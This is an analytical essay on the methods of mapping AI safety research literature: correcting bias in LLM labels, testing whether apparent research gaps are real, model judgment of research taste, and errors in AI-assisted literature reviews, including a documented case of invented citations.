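Some map-makers already collect the labels needed for a simple version of this correction. Pugh and colleagues, for example, labelled random samples of the abstracts their LLM kept and rejected. The LLM kept about 7,300 papers as biology, but the error rates in the samples imply that the true number was about 8,600, give or take roughly 800.

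Egami and colleagues tested their method on real datasets with known answers. On a misinformation dataset, an LLM's labels were 77.6% accurate. Estimating the share of texts in each category from the uncorrected labels gave an average bias of 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 0.6% of the time. With 100 hand labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias and its interval contained the true value 96.2% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for hand labels alone. On toxic text, where the LLM was only 56.6% accurate, the corrected estimate was barely better than hand labels alone.

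Even highly accurate labels need correction. In one simulation, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Uncorrected labels give a false impression of certainty because the interval shrinks as the number of papers grows, while the bias stays the same.

### "LLM hacking"

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how LLM labels affect research conclusions. "LLM hacking" is its term for wrong conclusions that result from a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings, whether intentional or not. In the study, 18 LLMs repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, such as detecting political ideology or misinformation, using several prompts each. This produced 13 million labels.

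The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with LLM labels, and counted the LLM-based conclusion as wrong if the two results differed in statistical significance or in the direction of the difference.

The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. This risk is the average of the error rates for cases where the human labels showed a significant difference and cases where they didn't. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, LLM labels produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, the LLM labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. When GPT-4o's labels detected a real effect,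 the estimated size was off by 41% on average.

High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. One combination of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93% but led to wrong conclusions on half of the hypotheses for its task. A dishonest researcher could also easily find a combination that gives a false positive. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

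These rates probably overstate the risk for maps of AI safety research. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones. The wrong conclusions also include cases where the p-value moved from just below 0.05 to just above it, and the risk was highest near that threshold. A 13-fold rise in safety papers is far from it. However, the test was too easy in one respect, because the researchers removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, and such borderline cases are common in AI safety. The results are most relevant to small differences, such as whether one conference publishes slightly more safety research than another.

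Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. Replacing some LLM labels with human ones, without a statistical correction, left false positives at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels alone reduced them to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method also controlled false positives, but they missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix of LLM and human labels. Using 1,000 human labels alone had the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

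This result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' proof that a good correction beats hand labels alone. The proof concerns estimating a single overall share from large samples, while Baumann and colleagues tested differences between groups, often with few hand labels in each group and weak classifiers. The corrections add something when the classifier is accurate and the sample is large. Otherwise, the hand labels supply nearly all the reliable information.

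### How many hand labels a correction needs

The number of expert labels needed depends on what the map-maker wants to claim. The 100 labels in Egami and colleagues' experiments were enough for fairly common categories, but a random sample of 100 papers from a collection that is 2.5% safety papers would contain only two or three of them. For regressions with several variables, *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels because the corrections were unstable with fewer. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for planning the sample size. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) includes worked examples of two free packages, ppi_py and dsl, that carry out the corrections.

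Estimating a growth rate requires hand labels from both ends of the period. For a conference map, the most efficient approach is probably to check every flagged paper from the early years, since there are only a few dozen, and use the remaining effort on papers the classifier rejected. A map that adds new papers each year needs new hand labels each year. Egami and colleagues exclude cases where the papers of interest were not available at the time of labelling, because the classifier may make different errors on them.

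None of the four main maps of AI safety research has published a sample that meets these methods' requirement that every paper, whether flagged or rejected, had a known chance of selection.

The corrections also work only if the hand labels are right. Suppose 2.5% of papers are about safety, and a labeller recognises 90% of them but wrongly includes 1% of the others. The labeller will label 3.2% of papers as safety, and every method above will adjust the classifier's estimate to 3.2% instead of 2.5%. ETO's coders agreed on only 75% of articles, so errors in the hand labels could easily be a larger problem than the classifier's own errors.

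*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to handle errors in the human labels. Two ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert labels part of that sample. The expert's labels are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the classifier's. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, the typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone. The expert can concentrate on papers the coders disagree on but must also read some they agree on. The corrected figure is still an estimate of what that expert would have decided under one definition of AI safety, and none of these methods corrects for coverage error.

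## Whether an apparent gap in the research is real

Many people consult a landscape map to find out what nobody is working on. Correcting the map's counts only partly helps them, because even exact counts cover only published work. Whether an area needs more work also depends on how much unpublished work exists and how much good more work would do.

### What people call a gap

An empty category suggests neglect only if a paper on the subject would have entered the collection and received the label. The map-maker can easily test the second condition by running ten known papers on the subject through the classifier and checking their labels. A category can also be empty because of how the categories are defined. None of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers mentions Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract. They acknowledge that this is partly a result of their definitions, which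 put most work on social bias under ethics. They therefore also recorded which vocabulary each abstract used for racial harm, whatever class the paper was in, and only 3 of the 254 papers about race used the vocabulary of safety. Research on such harm exists, including papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English, but its authors present it as ethics. The gap is real in how safety researchers frame their subject, even though the harm has been studied.

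A small number of papers suggests neglect only if paper counts track effort, and often they don't. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent workers do what it calls iterative alignment, improving a model by repeatedly adjusting its outputs. Most of them work in company teams that publish little. Arb's list for the year to November 2025 has 18 research outputs under the two headings with that name, compared with 22 listed for control. Judging effort by these counts would make control look like the larger activity.

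A research topic can have a small or falling share of papers because other topics grew. Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, "almost disappeared", falling from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Its share fell because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282, while the number on agent foundations went from 6 to about 8. Whether the topic was neglected depends on whether it needed to grow with the field.

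White space on a plot is the weakest evidence of a gap, because programs such as UMAP don't preserve the distances between groups. Even if the plot were accurate, an empty region would matter only if a worthwhile research question belonged there.

### Control, model organisms and AI welfare

The smallest categories on the two conference maps may look neglected. Besides control, they include model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so that researchers can study it) and AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally). The table compares the conference maps with Arb Research's hand-curated *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

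| Subfield | LessWrong tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | Arb Research, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | 2 | 22 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 | No such heading |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 | Outside its scope |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 | 6, on weapons of mass destruction |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 | 10 |
| All safety work listed | 2,328 | 2,182 | About 800 links |

The agreement between the two conference maps is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on DeepSeek models and all 17 of the tracker's subfields also appear among Silva and Oduro's 19. If one map filed a control paper under another subfield, the other would probably misfile it too.

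Coverage probably explains much of the difference for control. Both maps leave out workshops, preprints and forum posts, and Silva and Oduro also exclude the conferences' datasets-and-benchmarks tracks. Researchers also began using "AI control" in its present sense only around the end of 2023, so the tracker's eight-year total includes about five years with almost no control papers to find. Even if all nine of the tracker's control papers were among Arb Research's 22, the other 13 would be either missing from the conferences or filed under another label.

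Both conference maps count each paper under one subfield. A paper that tests whether a weaker, trusted model can catch a stronger one sabotaging its work could reasonably go under control, monitoring, safeguards or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures). Silva and Oduro let their model name a second subfield but publish counts only for the first. Counting the second labels too would show how many control papers were placed under other subfields, without any new classification.

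Giving each paper a single label also weakens Silva and Oduro's bigger claim, that the field has published almost nothing about the catastrophic risks its public case rests on. They base this on the 28 papers, or 1.3%, classified under control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk. But some of their subfields are methods, such as red-teaming, and others are risks, such as biorisk, so a paper that fits both is counted under only one. A paper on tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a pathogen might well go under red-teaming, which has 422 papers. If a fifth of those are about catastrophic misuse, the total rises to about 112 papers, or 5%, which is still small but four times the published share.

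Definitions also differ. Arb Research counts 22 outputs under control, but would count more under a broader definition, because it puts 17 outputs on monitoring a model's written reasoning under a separate heading. It has no heading for model organisms and deliberately excludes AI rights, so a reader who took its headings as a complete list of research topics would find two gaps that come entirely from how it organised the review.

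The last cause is classifier error. A small category's count limits how many papers the LLM could have wrongly added to it, but not how many it could have wrongly left out. The tracker lists 9 papers under control and 2,319 safety papers elsewhere. If the LLM had wrongly put 1% as many papers as that under control, the category would have at least 23 papers, so the rate of such mistakes must be below 0.4%. But if 1% of the papers filed elsewhere are really about control, the true number is about 32, and the published count would not reveal the error.

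Silva and Oduro's validation doesn't settle this either. Their main model and a second model agreed on which of seven groups of subfields a paper belonged to for 85% of papers (kappa = 0.83), but they report no agreement figure for single subfields. Control is grouped with seven other subfields, including safeguards and scheming, so the two models could agree on every paper's group and still disagree about the subfield of every control paper.

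Someone could separate most of these causes in an afternoon by looking up Arb Research's 22 control outputs in the tracker's published data. If an output is missing, the cause is the tracker's coverage. If it is listed under monitoring, the cause is the limit of one label per output, a different definition or a mistake, and the classifier's published reasoning would usually show which.

For now, the tracker's finding that conferences publish almost no control research seems fairly reliable, since even 32 control papers would be only 1.4% of the tracker's safety papers. In Arb Research's wider search, control makes up nearly 3% of the work listed for one year.

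### Other false gaps and hidden ones

A search can miss decades-old work because the vocabulary has changed. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko won the US championship of the role-playing game *Traveller TCS* in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting a loophole in the rules. Alignment researchers now call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal but not its intention. A search for that phrase would not find Lenat's 1983 paper.

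New topics may have no category. Arb Research lists 17 outputs on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Neither conference map has a category for this topic, so these papers are scattered across other categories. The conference maps also miss much of the older theoretical work, because it appears only on forums. Most of the work in Kirchner and colleagues' foundations cluster came from the Alignment Forum, which neither map covers.

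A strict threshold can also make a subfield look emptier than it is. Silva and Oduro dropped 990 candidate papers because safety was only a side note in them. A paper that proves a general theorem about learning systems and mentions safety only in the last sentence of its abstract would probably fall below that threshold, even if alignment theorists rely on the result. Subfields where this is common will look emptier than those where authors emphasize their safety motives.

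The opposite mistake is to miss a real gap because an area looks busy, although few of its papers address the problem that matters. Catch-all categories cause many of these mistakes. Interpretability is the largest subfield on both maps, with 657 and 761 papers, but Silva and Oduro's rules include papers that offer general insight into how models reason, even when it comes from toy models. The total is therefore not evidence that many people are using interpretability to catch a deceptive model. A funder who wanted to support that work could see 761 papers and decide that it was already well covered.

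Papers that borrow safety terms have the same effect. When one of the authors reviewed disagreements between models in that study, the wrongly kept papers included some on the security of narrow models, such as image classifiers. Enough of these would make it look as if there is more research on protecting highly capable systems than there is. Hidden gaps are probably more dangerous than false ones, because people are more likely to check a category that looks empty than one that looks full.

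### Checking a candidate gap

The most direct check is to read papers in the neighbouring categories. On the tracker, missing control papers are most likely to be under red-teaming, safeguards, scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge), monitoring, or scheming and deception, which together hold 736 papers. If an expert reads 100 of these at random and finds three on control, the best estimate is 22 missing papers, though the true number could be from about 5 to 60. If the expert finds none, there could still be up to about 22, more than twice the published count. Because the control category is so small, it makes more sense to read all 736 abstracts, which would take about 25 hours at two minutes each.

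A second search should use different words. For AI control, these might include "sabotage", "untrusted model", "containment", "insider threat" and "boxing", an older term for isolating a dangerous AI. Following citations from a few known papers helps more, because it doesn't depend on guessing the right words.

Specialists can name unpublished and forthcoming work that no search will find. Asking them which papers are missing is better than asking whether the area is neglected, because anyone can check a list of papers. But specialists mostly know their own networks. The tracker's makers could examine 954 safety papers from 2026 in full, and only 150 of those had a link to a safety organisation or funder they track. People at those organisations may not have heard of many of the others.

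Ecologists estimate animal populations with a method called capture–recapture, which can also estimate how many papers every search has missed. Suppose one search finds 40 papers on a topic and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The first search found 20 of the second's 30 papers, or two thirds. If it finds two thirds of all papers on the topic, its 40 papers imply a total of 60:

total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

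Together the searches found 50 different papers, so about 10 remain unseen. Because these numbers are small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to about 70.

The formula assumes that a paper found by one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Literature searches usually break this assumption. If both searches use the standard vocabulary and another 40 papers use different words, the estimate is still 60 but the true total is 100. Two LLM classifiers reading the same abstracts would underestimate the total badly for this reason. The estimate can also be too high. If one search covers conferences and the other covers a forum, and only 3 papers appear in both, the formula gives 400. That figure would mostly reflect how seldom people who post on the forum submit to conferences.

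Adding a third search that works differently, such as one based on citations, gives three pairs of searches to compare. If two pairs give estimates of about 60 papers and the third gives 110, at least one assumption is wrong and the lower figure can't be relied on. Agreement among all three pairs is reassuring only if the searches don't all miss the same kind of paper.

### Can models judge which gaps matter?

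Once a gap has passed these checks, someone still has to decide whether it is worth filling. LLMs would be useful for this because a map can produce dozens of candidate gaps. But the tracker's makers judged LLMs poor at scoring papers for relevance to extinction risk, though they give no figures.

The most relevant measurement is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

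Other researchers who had scored the proposals agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The margin of error is about ten percentage points for each model, so the ranking among models means little. Two of the models near chance, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the strongest at the time on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests doesn't seem to predict doing well on this task.

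The headline figure may understate what a model could do with a list of gaps. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and comparing those proposals is closer to choosing between research areas. If the headline figure and the 69% come from the same settings, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

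Readers on LessWrong objected that the comparison was unfair because only the researchers could discuss their answers. Baig replied that a good reasoning model should use its thinking time better than it would in a staged discussion, but accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion. Another reader noted that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models couldn't search the web. Both objections are reasonable, and the second applies to the reference labels as much as to the models, because ten minutes is very little time to decide whether a line of research is worth months of work.

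The human results may matter more than the models' scores. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers made after a discussion and with strong confidence. The 92 pairs in the test are therefore unusually clear cases. Most comparisons between candidate gaps would probably be less clear, with no settled expert answer for a model to match.

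Models are much better at research once someone has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight fixed research problems and measured how efficiently they designed experiments to solve them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a November 2026 post about automating safety research, frmsaul argues that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving and why.

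Two other benchmarks come closer to testing judgment about what researchers should work on next. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature in four research areas as it stood in 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models were much worse than human researchers at anticipating both the ideas and the literature that people built on. But a proposal that fills a real gap might fail this test because nobody else thought of it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a low match doesn't imply low quality, so they asked experts to judge proposals and papers that matched nothing, without knowing the source. The experts rated the models' ideas as less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human ones, so unusual taste doesn't fully explain the models' low scores.

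*TastyBench* tested whether models could predict which papers would gain citations fastest, and the models did badly. Its creators doubt that citation speed is a good measure of research taste. Citation speed is an especially poor measure for judging gaps, because a paper in a neglected area has few people to cite it.

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can tell which gaps in a landscape map are real. A map-maker could build such a test by removing one subfield's papers from a complete collection and having models distinguish that artificial gap from real ones. Models may do well at this, because they can find the missing papers with a search tool and a person can then open the papers to confirm that they exist. It is much easier to verify that a gap is false than that it is important.

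### Why a rough map can still be useful

The case for rough maps is that people choose research topics even without a reliable map, often from conversations and whatever they happened to read. A list of candidate gaps at least covers areas their friends don't work on, and is now cheap to make. Silva and Oduro cut their classification costs about 81% by running a long prompt only on papers that had passed a short one.

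A high error rate can be tolerable if someone checks the list of apparent gaps. Suppose a map shows ten, only three are real, and checking each takes two days. A team would spend 20 days finding three real gaps, which is much less than a year spent on a project that others have already done. This argument fails if a funder announces a programme for all ten without checking them. It is also weaker in fields where most work is unpublished, since two days of searching might not reveal that a company has a large team on the problem.

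A checked list of gaps can still miss topics within the categories that look full, because nobody checks those categories. Map-makers could read 50 random papers from one of the largest categories each time. If only two of 50 interpretability papers were about detecting deception, the subfield of 761 papers would contain about 30 on that topic, and it would belong on the list too.

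## AI-assisted literature review of alignment research

Newcomers need a review, not just a count of papers, to learn what the papers found, and reviewers of a field this large often hand parts of the work to LLMs. Software searches for papers, screens out the irrelevant ones and assigns the rest to themes, and it can lose relevant papers at any of these steps. A person or an LLM then summarises and cites the remaining papers, and can attribute false statements to them.

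### How losses multiply

Suppose 1,000 relevant papers exist. The search finds 90% of them, the screen keeps 80% of those, and the sorting step puts 90% of those under the right theme. The share that ends up where a reader would look is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.648

or about 65%. The search never finds 100 papers, the screen rejects 180, and 72 are in the review but under the wrong heading. Each step looks respectable by itself, and the reader sees only the 648 papers that came through.

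Multiplying the rates gives the exact final recall only if each rate describes the papers that survived the earlier steps. If a map-maker tested each step separately on one common sample, final recall depends on whether the steps fail on the same papers. It could be as high as 80%, if the screen also rejects every paper that the search or the sorting step misses, or as low as 60%, if no paper fails more than one step. Some overlap is likely, because unusual wording makes a paper hard for both a keyword search and a classifier. Overlap raises final recall but concentrates the losses in papers with unusual wording.

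Uneven losses also distort comparisons. If the search finds 95% of conference papers but only 50% of forum posts, and the later steps work equally well on both, the review includes 68% of the conference papers and 36% of the forum posts. A subfield that publishes on forums would then falsely appear little more than half the size of an equally large one that publishes at conferences.

### Screening before and after LLMs

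Researchers have tried to automate screening for two decades. De la Torre-López and colleagues found 34 studies, published up to mid-2021, on using AI in systematic reviews, which are reviews that follow a fixed protocol for finding and selecting papers. More than half of the studies, 18, dealt with selecting papers. The earliest, from 2006, trained a neural network on words from titles and abstracts, and introduced a measure that later studies adopted, the work saved at 95% recall:

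work saved = share of papers nobody has to read − 5%

If a program lets reviewers skip 70% of the papers and still find 95% of the relevant ones, its work saved over random sampling is 65%. The formula subtracts 5% because reviewers who read a random 95% of the papers, skipping the other 5%, would also expect to find 95% of the relevant ones.

This standard allows a 5% loss, which is risky for a map of small subfields. Silva and Oduro count only 28 papers on catastrophic risks among their 2,182 safety papers. A screen with 95% recall that found 2,182 papers would miss about 115 others, roughly four times the number on catastrophic risks, and still meet the standard.

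The measure also excludes papers that the search never found. For their own review, De la Torre-López and colleagues searched five databases and had 6,610 references after removing duplicates. Reading titles and abstracts left 44 candidates. They then went through the candidates' reference lists, a method called backward snowballing, and added six more. The database search had therefore missed at least 6 of 50 candidates, or 12%. Snowballing can't find papers that none of the candidates cite, so the true share may be larger.

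Their figures also show how rare relevant papers can be, as only 0.7% of the references became candidates. Pugh and colleagues' LLM found about 80% of the biology papers in their collection and, by their figures, wrongly kept about 2.5% of the others. If an LLM with those error rates screened a collection in which 0.7% of the papers were relevant, fewer than one in five of the papers it kept would be relevant.

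Such a screen can still be worth using. It would leave about 200 of 6,610 references to read, and a person could remove the wrong ones in a day. The more serious problem is the 20% of relevant papers that it rejected, because nobody would read them.

### The Shallow Review of 2025

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the best-documented AI-assisted review of the field, because the team published its data and code and reported what went wrong. It is the third in an annual series and covers the year to 30 November 2025. It sorts about 800 links into about 70 research agendas, each with a short description, some researchers' names and, where the team found any, published criticisms. The team calls it shallow because its members are not specialists in most of these agendas and spent about two hours on each entry.

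*Methodology*, a page on the review's website, describes how the team began by hand and built a pipeline after about 300 links. Software collected more than 3,000 links from arXiv, forums, conference pages and other people's reading lists. An LLM then removed the irrelevant ones and sorted the rest into agendas. The team also used LLMs to extract details such as titles from pages and to do the final formatting. It gave the LLM one simple task at a time and watched the results closely.

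This was not enough. The team reports that AI scraping misses "lots of things" and that the LLM's filtering and sorting had systematic omissions. It does not say which papers the LLM tended to miss or how many. It also mentions "LLM laziness", a model's tendency to skip items in a long task, which heavy users know about but, as far as the team knows, nobody has properly studied.

The team responded by setting the LLM filter to keep doubtful links, manually checking everything it kept, and reclassifying the links and papers. To recover wrongly rejected papers, the team added many links by hand. For most of the agendas that seemed to have no output, it also asked people working on them whether it had missed anything. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed a draft of about 80 pages, and the team then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

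The review gives different totals for the same process. In one passage, about 700 of more than 2,000 links were included. In another, about 800 of more than 3,000 were included, and the published data contain 3,300 candidates. The share of links included is between 24% and 35%, depending on the figures used. Neither percentage is the LLM's acceptance rate, because people added many of the final links themselves.

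The totals are also a poor measure of the field's growth. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The team attributes the increase to searching harder and to growth in the field, which it estimates at around 20% a year. If research output grew at that rate, 300 links would have become about 360, and the rest of the increase would come from the wider search and other changes in the review.

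The team drafted the taxonomy themselves, starting from the previous year's list, because AI did poorly at revising the categories to fit the collected papers. They split and merged agendas as they worked through them, and expect to have to adapt the list each year.

### Titles that did not exist

After publication, a reader writing on behalf of AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, reported errors in the entry on its work. The entry listed three outputs with links to real work by the company, but none of the titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment", existed. It also cited a nonexistent critical article, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", with a placeholder web address that contained the word "example". The reader described the titles as plausible composites of the company's themes, suspected that LLM text had slipped through review, and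 did not know how many other sections had the same problem.

The team corrected the entry, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, which now lists the three real papers that the reader supplied and no longer cites the invented critique. When someone else asked how much AI had helped write the post, a team member replied in the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that the review was "written entirely by us" and pointed to the list of LLM uses.

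That reply is compatible with the invented titles, because people can write every description while a program fills in the references. The errors fit this explanation. A working link with a false title suggests that the search succeeded and that an LLM later generated the title instead of copying it. The placeholder address looks like an unfilled part of a template.

The published lists still contain smaller errors. The 57 outputs under red-teaming include two works twice, Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" and its auditing tool Petri. The review credits "Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents" to Sam Marks and others in one section and to Trenton Bricken and others in another. These errors would not mislead a reader about the field, but a careful team and dozens of outside readers missed them. A specialist who checks a section for missing work will probably not compare every title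 and author with the original.

About 800 links were included, and three of them (0.4%) are known to have had invented titles, all in the entry for one agenda. A random check of 50 links would have had about an 18% chance of including any of the three. Checking one output from each of the roughly 70 agendas would have caught the problem, because every output in that entry had a false title.

Software can find dead links. It can also catch an invented title on a working link by comparing the title in the review with the one on the page. Neither check catches a real paper cited for something it doesn't show, so someone has to read the paper to find that error.

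### Can an agent replace the search?

Deep-research agents are LLM products that search the web over many steps and then write a report with references. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) tested how well they find and organise the papers that experts chose. The researchers took 72 highly cited surveys about LLMs, each with a published taxonomy, and recorded where the experts had placed 3,815 cited papers. In late 2025 they gave seven agents only a survey's topic and asked for a taxonomy filled with papers. OpenAI's o3 agent did best and found 20.9% of the experts' papers, while four of the seven found less than 7%.

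Zhang and colleagues later ran three newer agents on the same surveys. The table compares them with two from the first round.

| Agent | Round | Papers listed per survey | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | First | 35 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | First | 43 | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | Second | 94 | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Second | 171 | 25.1% | 8.0% |
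| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | Second | 66 | 20.9% | 18.7% |

The newer OpenAI agent listed 59 more papers per survey than o3 but found only one or two more of the experts' papers. The second round was harder in one respect, because the agents got a neutral description of the topic instead of the survey's title and were told not to copy existing surveys. Models released since then may do better.

These figures measure agreement with one team's selection, so they do not show that experts find five times as many relevant papers as an agent. A second team writing on the same topic would also have chosen differently. The study had no human baseline for finding papers, so it is unknown how much of the experts' list another specialist would have reproduced. If an agent lists a relevant paper that the survey left out, that also counts as a mistake. o3 listed only 35 papers, so even if all of them had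 been on the experts' list, its recall would have been about 67%.

Some details of the first round probably lowered the scores. Three agents, including Qwen, had instructions to list only papers with an arXiv version, so they could not return papers published only elsewhere. A template error gave Google's Gemini "LLM alignment" as the field of every survey. The surveys span eight subfields of AI, and the recall figures pool them, so the benchmark has no separate figure for finding alignment papers. The o3 result was above its three-run average of 17.8%.

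### Can a model organise the papers?

In the second test, Zhang and colleagues gave models the experts' exact papers and asked only for a taxonomy. Two graduate students who had not seen the expert versions did the same task for 10 of the surveys. The table gives the adjusted Rand index of the groupings and a path score, which compares the chain of category names above each paper. The path score adds up the differences in meaning between matched names, adds 1 for every level without a match, and converts this cost into a score:

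path score = 1 / (1 + cost)

A paper with matching names but one missing level would therefore score 50%. Models build shallower trees than people do, so the table uses a version of the score that first collapses the expert's tree to the depth of the model's tree.

| Comparison on 10 surveys | Adjusted Rand index | Path score |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 0.23 | 51% |
| Students with experts | 0.46 | 54% |
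| Models with experts | 0.36 | 39% |
| Models with each other | 0.46 | 50% |

On the first measure, the models are closer to the experts than the two students are to each other, which shows no clear human advantage. On the second, the students beat the comparison model on all 10 surveys, by 13 points on average. However, this score depends mostly on category names. When Zhang and colleagues kept the experts' categories but shuffled the papers among them at random, the score was still 77%. The students' lead is therefore better evidence that they name categories as experts do than that they sort papers more accurately.

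One published example also casts doubt on the human result. A student's tree for a survey of LLM agents sorts the papers into nearly the same groups as the expert's, with similar names, such as "Tool Development" for "Tool Creation". Both trees make a survey of knowledge graph embeddings the only paper under long-term memory. Two people would rarely arrive at that independently from titles and abstracts. Zhang and colleagues asked the students not to look up the surveys and excluded a third person whose work failed an independence check, but that check compared the students with one another, not with the published surveys. If a student partly remembered some of the surveys, the human lead is too large.

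The models' clearest weakness is the shape of their taxonomies. The experts' taxonomies average 4.9 levels, and none of the 70 sets of model taxonomies averaged more than 4. Models also tend to split papers too finely. Given the same papers, GPT-5.6-sol made an average of 28 categories per survey, compared with the experts' 14, and 44% of its categories held a single paper, compared with 17% of the experts'. On a map of alignment research, each single-paper category could look like a neglected topic. In a separate analysis of 1,000 model-made taxonomies, 78% lacked a core branch of the subject. Arb Research doesn't say what was wrong with its own AI-built taxonomy, but these problems are likely candidates.

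### How far the results carry over to alignment

TaxoBench's recall figures are probably optimistic for alignment research, at least for an agent that searches the open web. Papers cited in popular surveys of LLMs are among the easiest to find, and most have an abstract and a stable identifier, which Alignment Forum posts usually lack. The usual rules for systematic reviews would also exclude many of these posts. De la Torre-López and colleagues, for example, excluded every publication without evidence of peer review.

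The figures are less informative about a review that starts from known sources. Much of the informal alignment literature is on two websites, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, and Arb Research could collect every Alignment Forum post directly, without an agent to search for them. When a literature is concentrated in so few places, downloading everything and then screening it will probably find more than an open-ended search. Screening is then the weak point, because its accuracy on abstracts may not hold for posts that don't state their main claim until well into the text.

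Missing identifiers also make duplicates harder to remove. The same alignment work may appear as a paper, a company blog post and a forum post, each with its own address and sometimes its own title. Duplicate database records often share an identifier that software can match, but without one, the software has to match titles. One list included "Agentic Misalignment" twice, under titles that differed only in capitalization.

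The findings on taxonomies seem likely to carry over to alignment research. Every model family that Zhang and colleagues tested produced shallow trees. They also tested one model on two surveys outside their main set, covering finance and medicine, and it again split the papers too finely.

### The case for and against

The main argument for using LLMs is that they save time. At five minutes each, reading 3,300 links would take 275 hours, or about seven working weeks. The team also spent two hours on each of about 70 agendas, or roughly 140 hours more. Without a filter, a small team would probably have produced a narrower review or none. The team expects a review this detailed to eventually become too big to do by hand, even with LLM help, and is considering updating it continuously instead of once a year.

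LLMs may also be more consistent than people. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agreement about which papers belong together was twice as high among the models as between the two students (0.46 against 0.23). But some of the models' agreement comes from their shared tendency to build wide, shallow trees, unlike the experts'.

The main argument against AI-assisted review is that other people reuse the results. A reader can ignore a paper that was wrongly included, but someone making a later map may download the whole list. The maker of *The Guardrail*, a site that selects safety papers with an LLM, believes that the model "catches most things" and greatly reduces the work of filtering. That is useful to someone choosing what to read this week. But if a later map treated the site's selection as complete, it would also lack every paper the LLM had missed. Kirchner and colleagues' data showed a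 false decline in alignment papers for this reason, because they used outdated lists that other people had compiled.

Errors can also pass into training and test data. OpenAlex trained its current classifier on topics that an LLM had chosen for 2 million works, so a systematic mistake by that LLM would affect the labels of many millions more. TaxoBench uses published surveys as its standard of correct organisation. If future benchmarks of this kind include LLM-written surveys, models will score higher for organising papers as earlier models did.

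### Safeguards

Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of improving a model's taxonomy, and most of the obvious ones failed. Adding summaries of the papers to their abstracts lowered agreement with the experts for most of the stronger models. Summaries written by people did little better than those written by an LLM. More reasoning effort improved the results of three models out of eight and worsened the rest. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for a tree as deep as the experts', it did so by splitting the papers even further, and its adjusted Rand index fell from 0.29 to 0.15. In a separate test on 15 surveys, giving GPT-5 the experts' number of categories raised the index from 0.13 to 0.21. Someone mapping a new literature has no expert taxonomy to take that number from, but could decide on one in advance, as Arb Research in effect did by drafting its own list of agendas.

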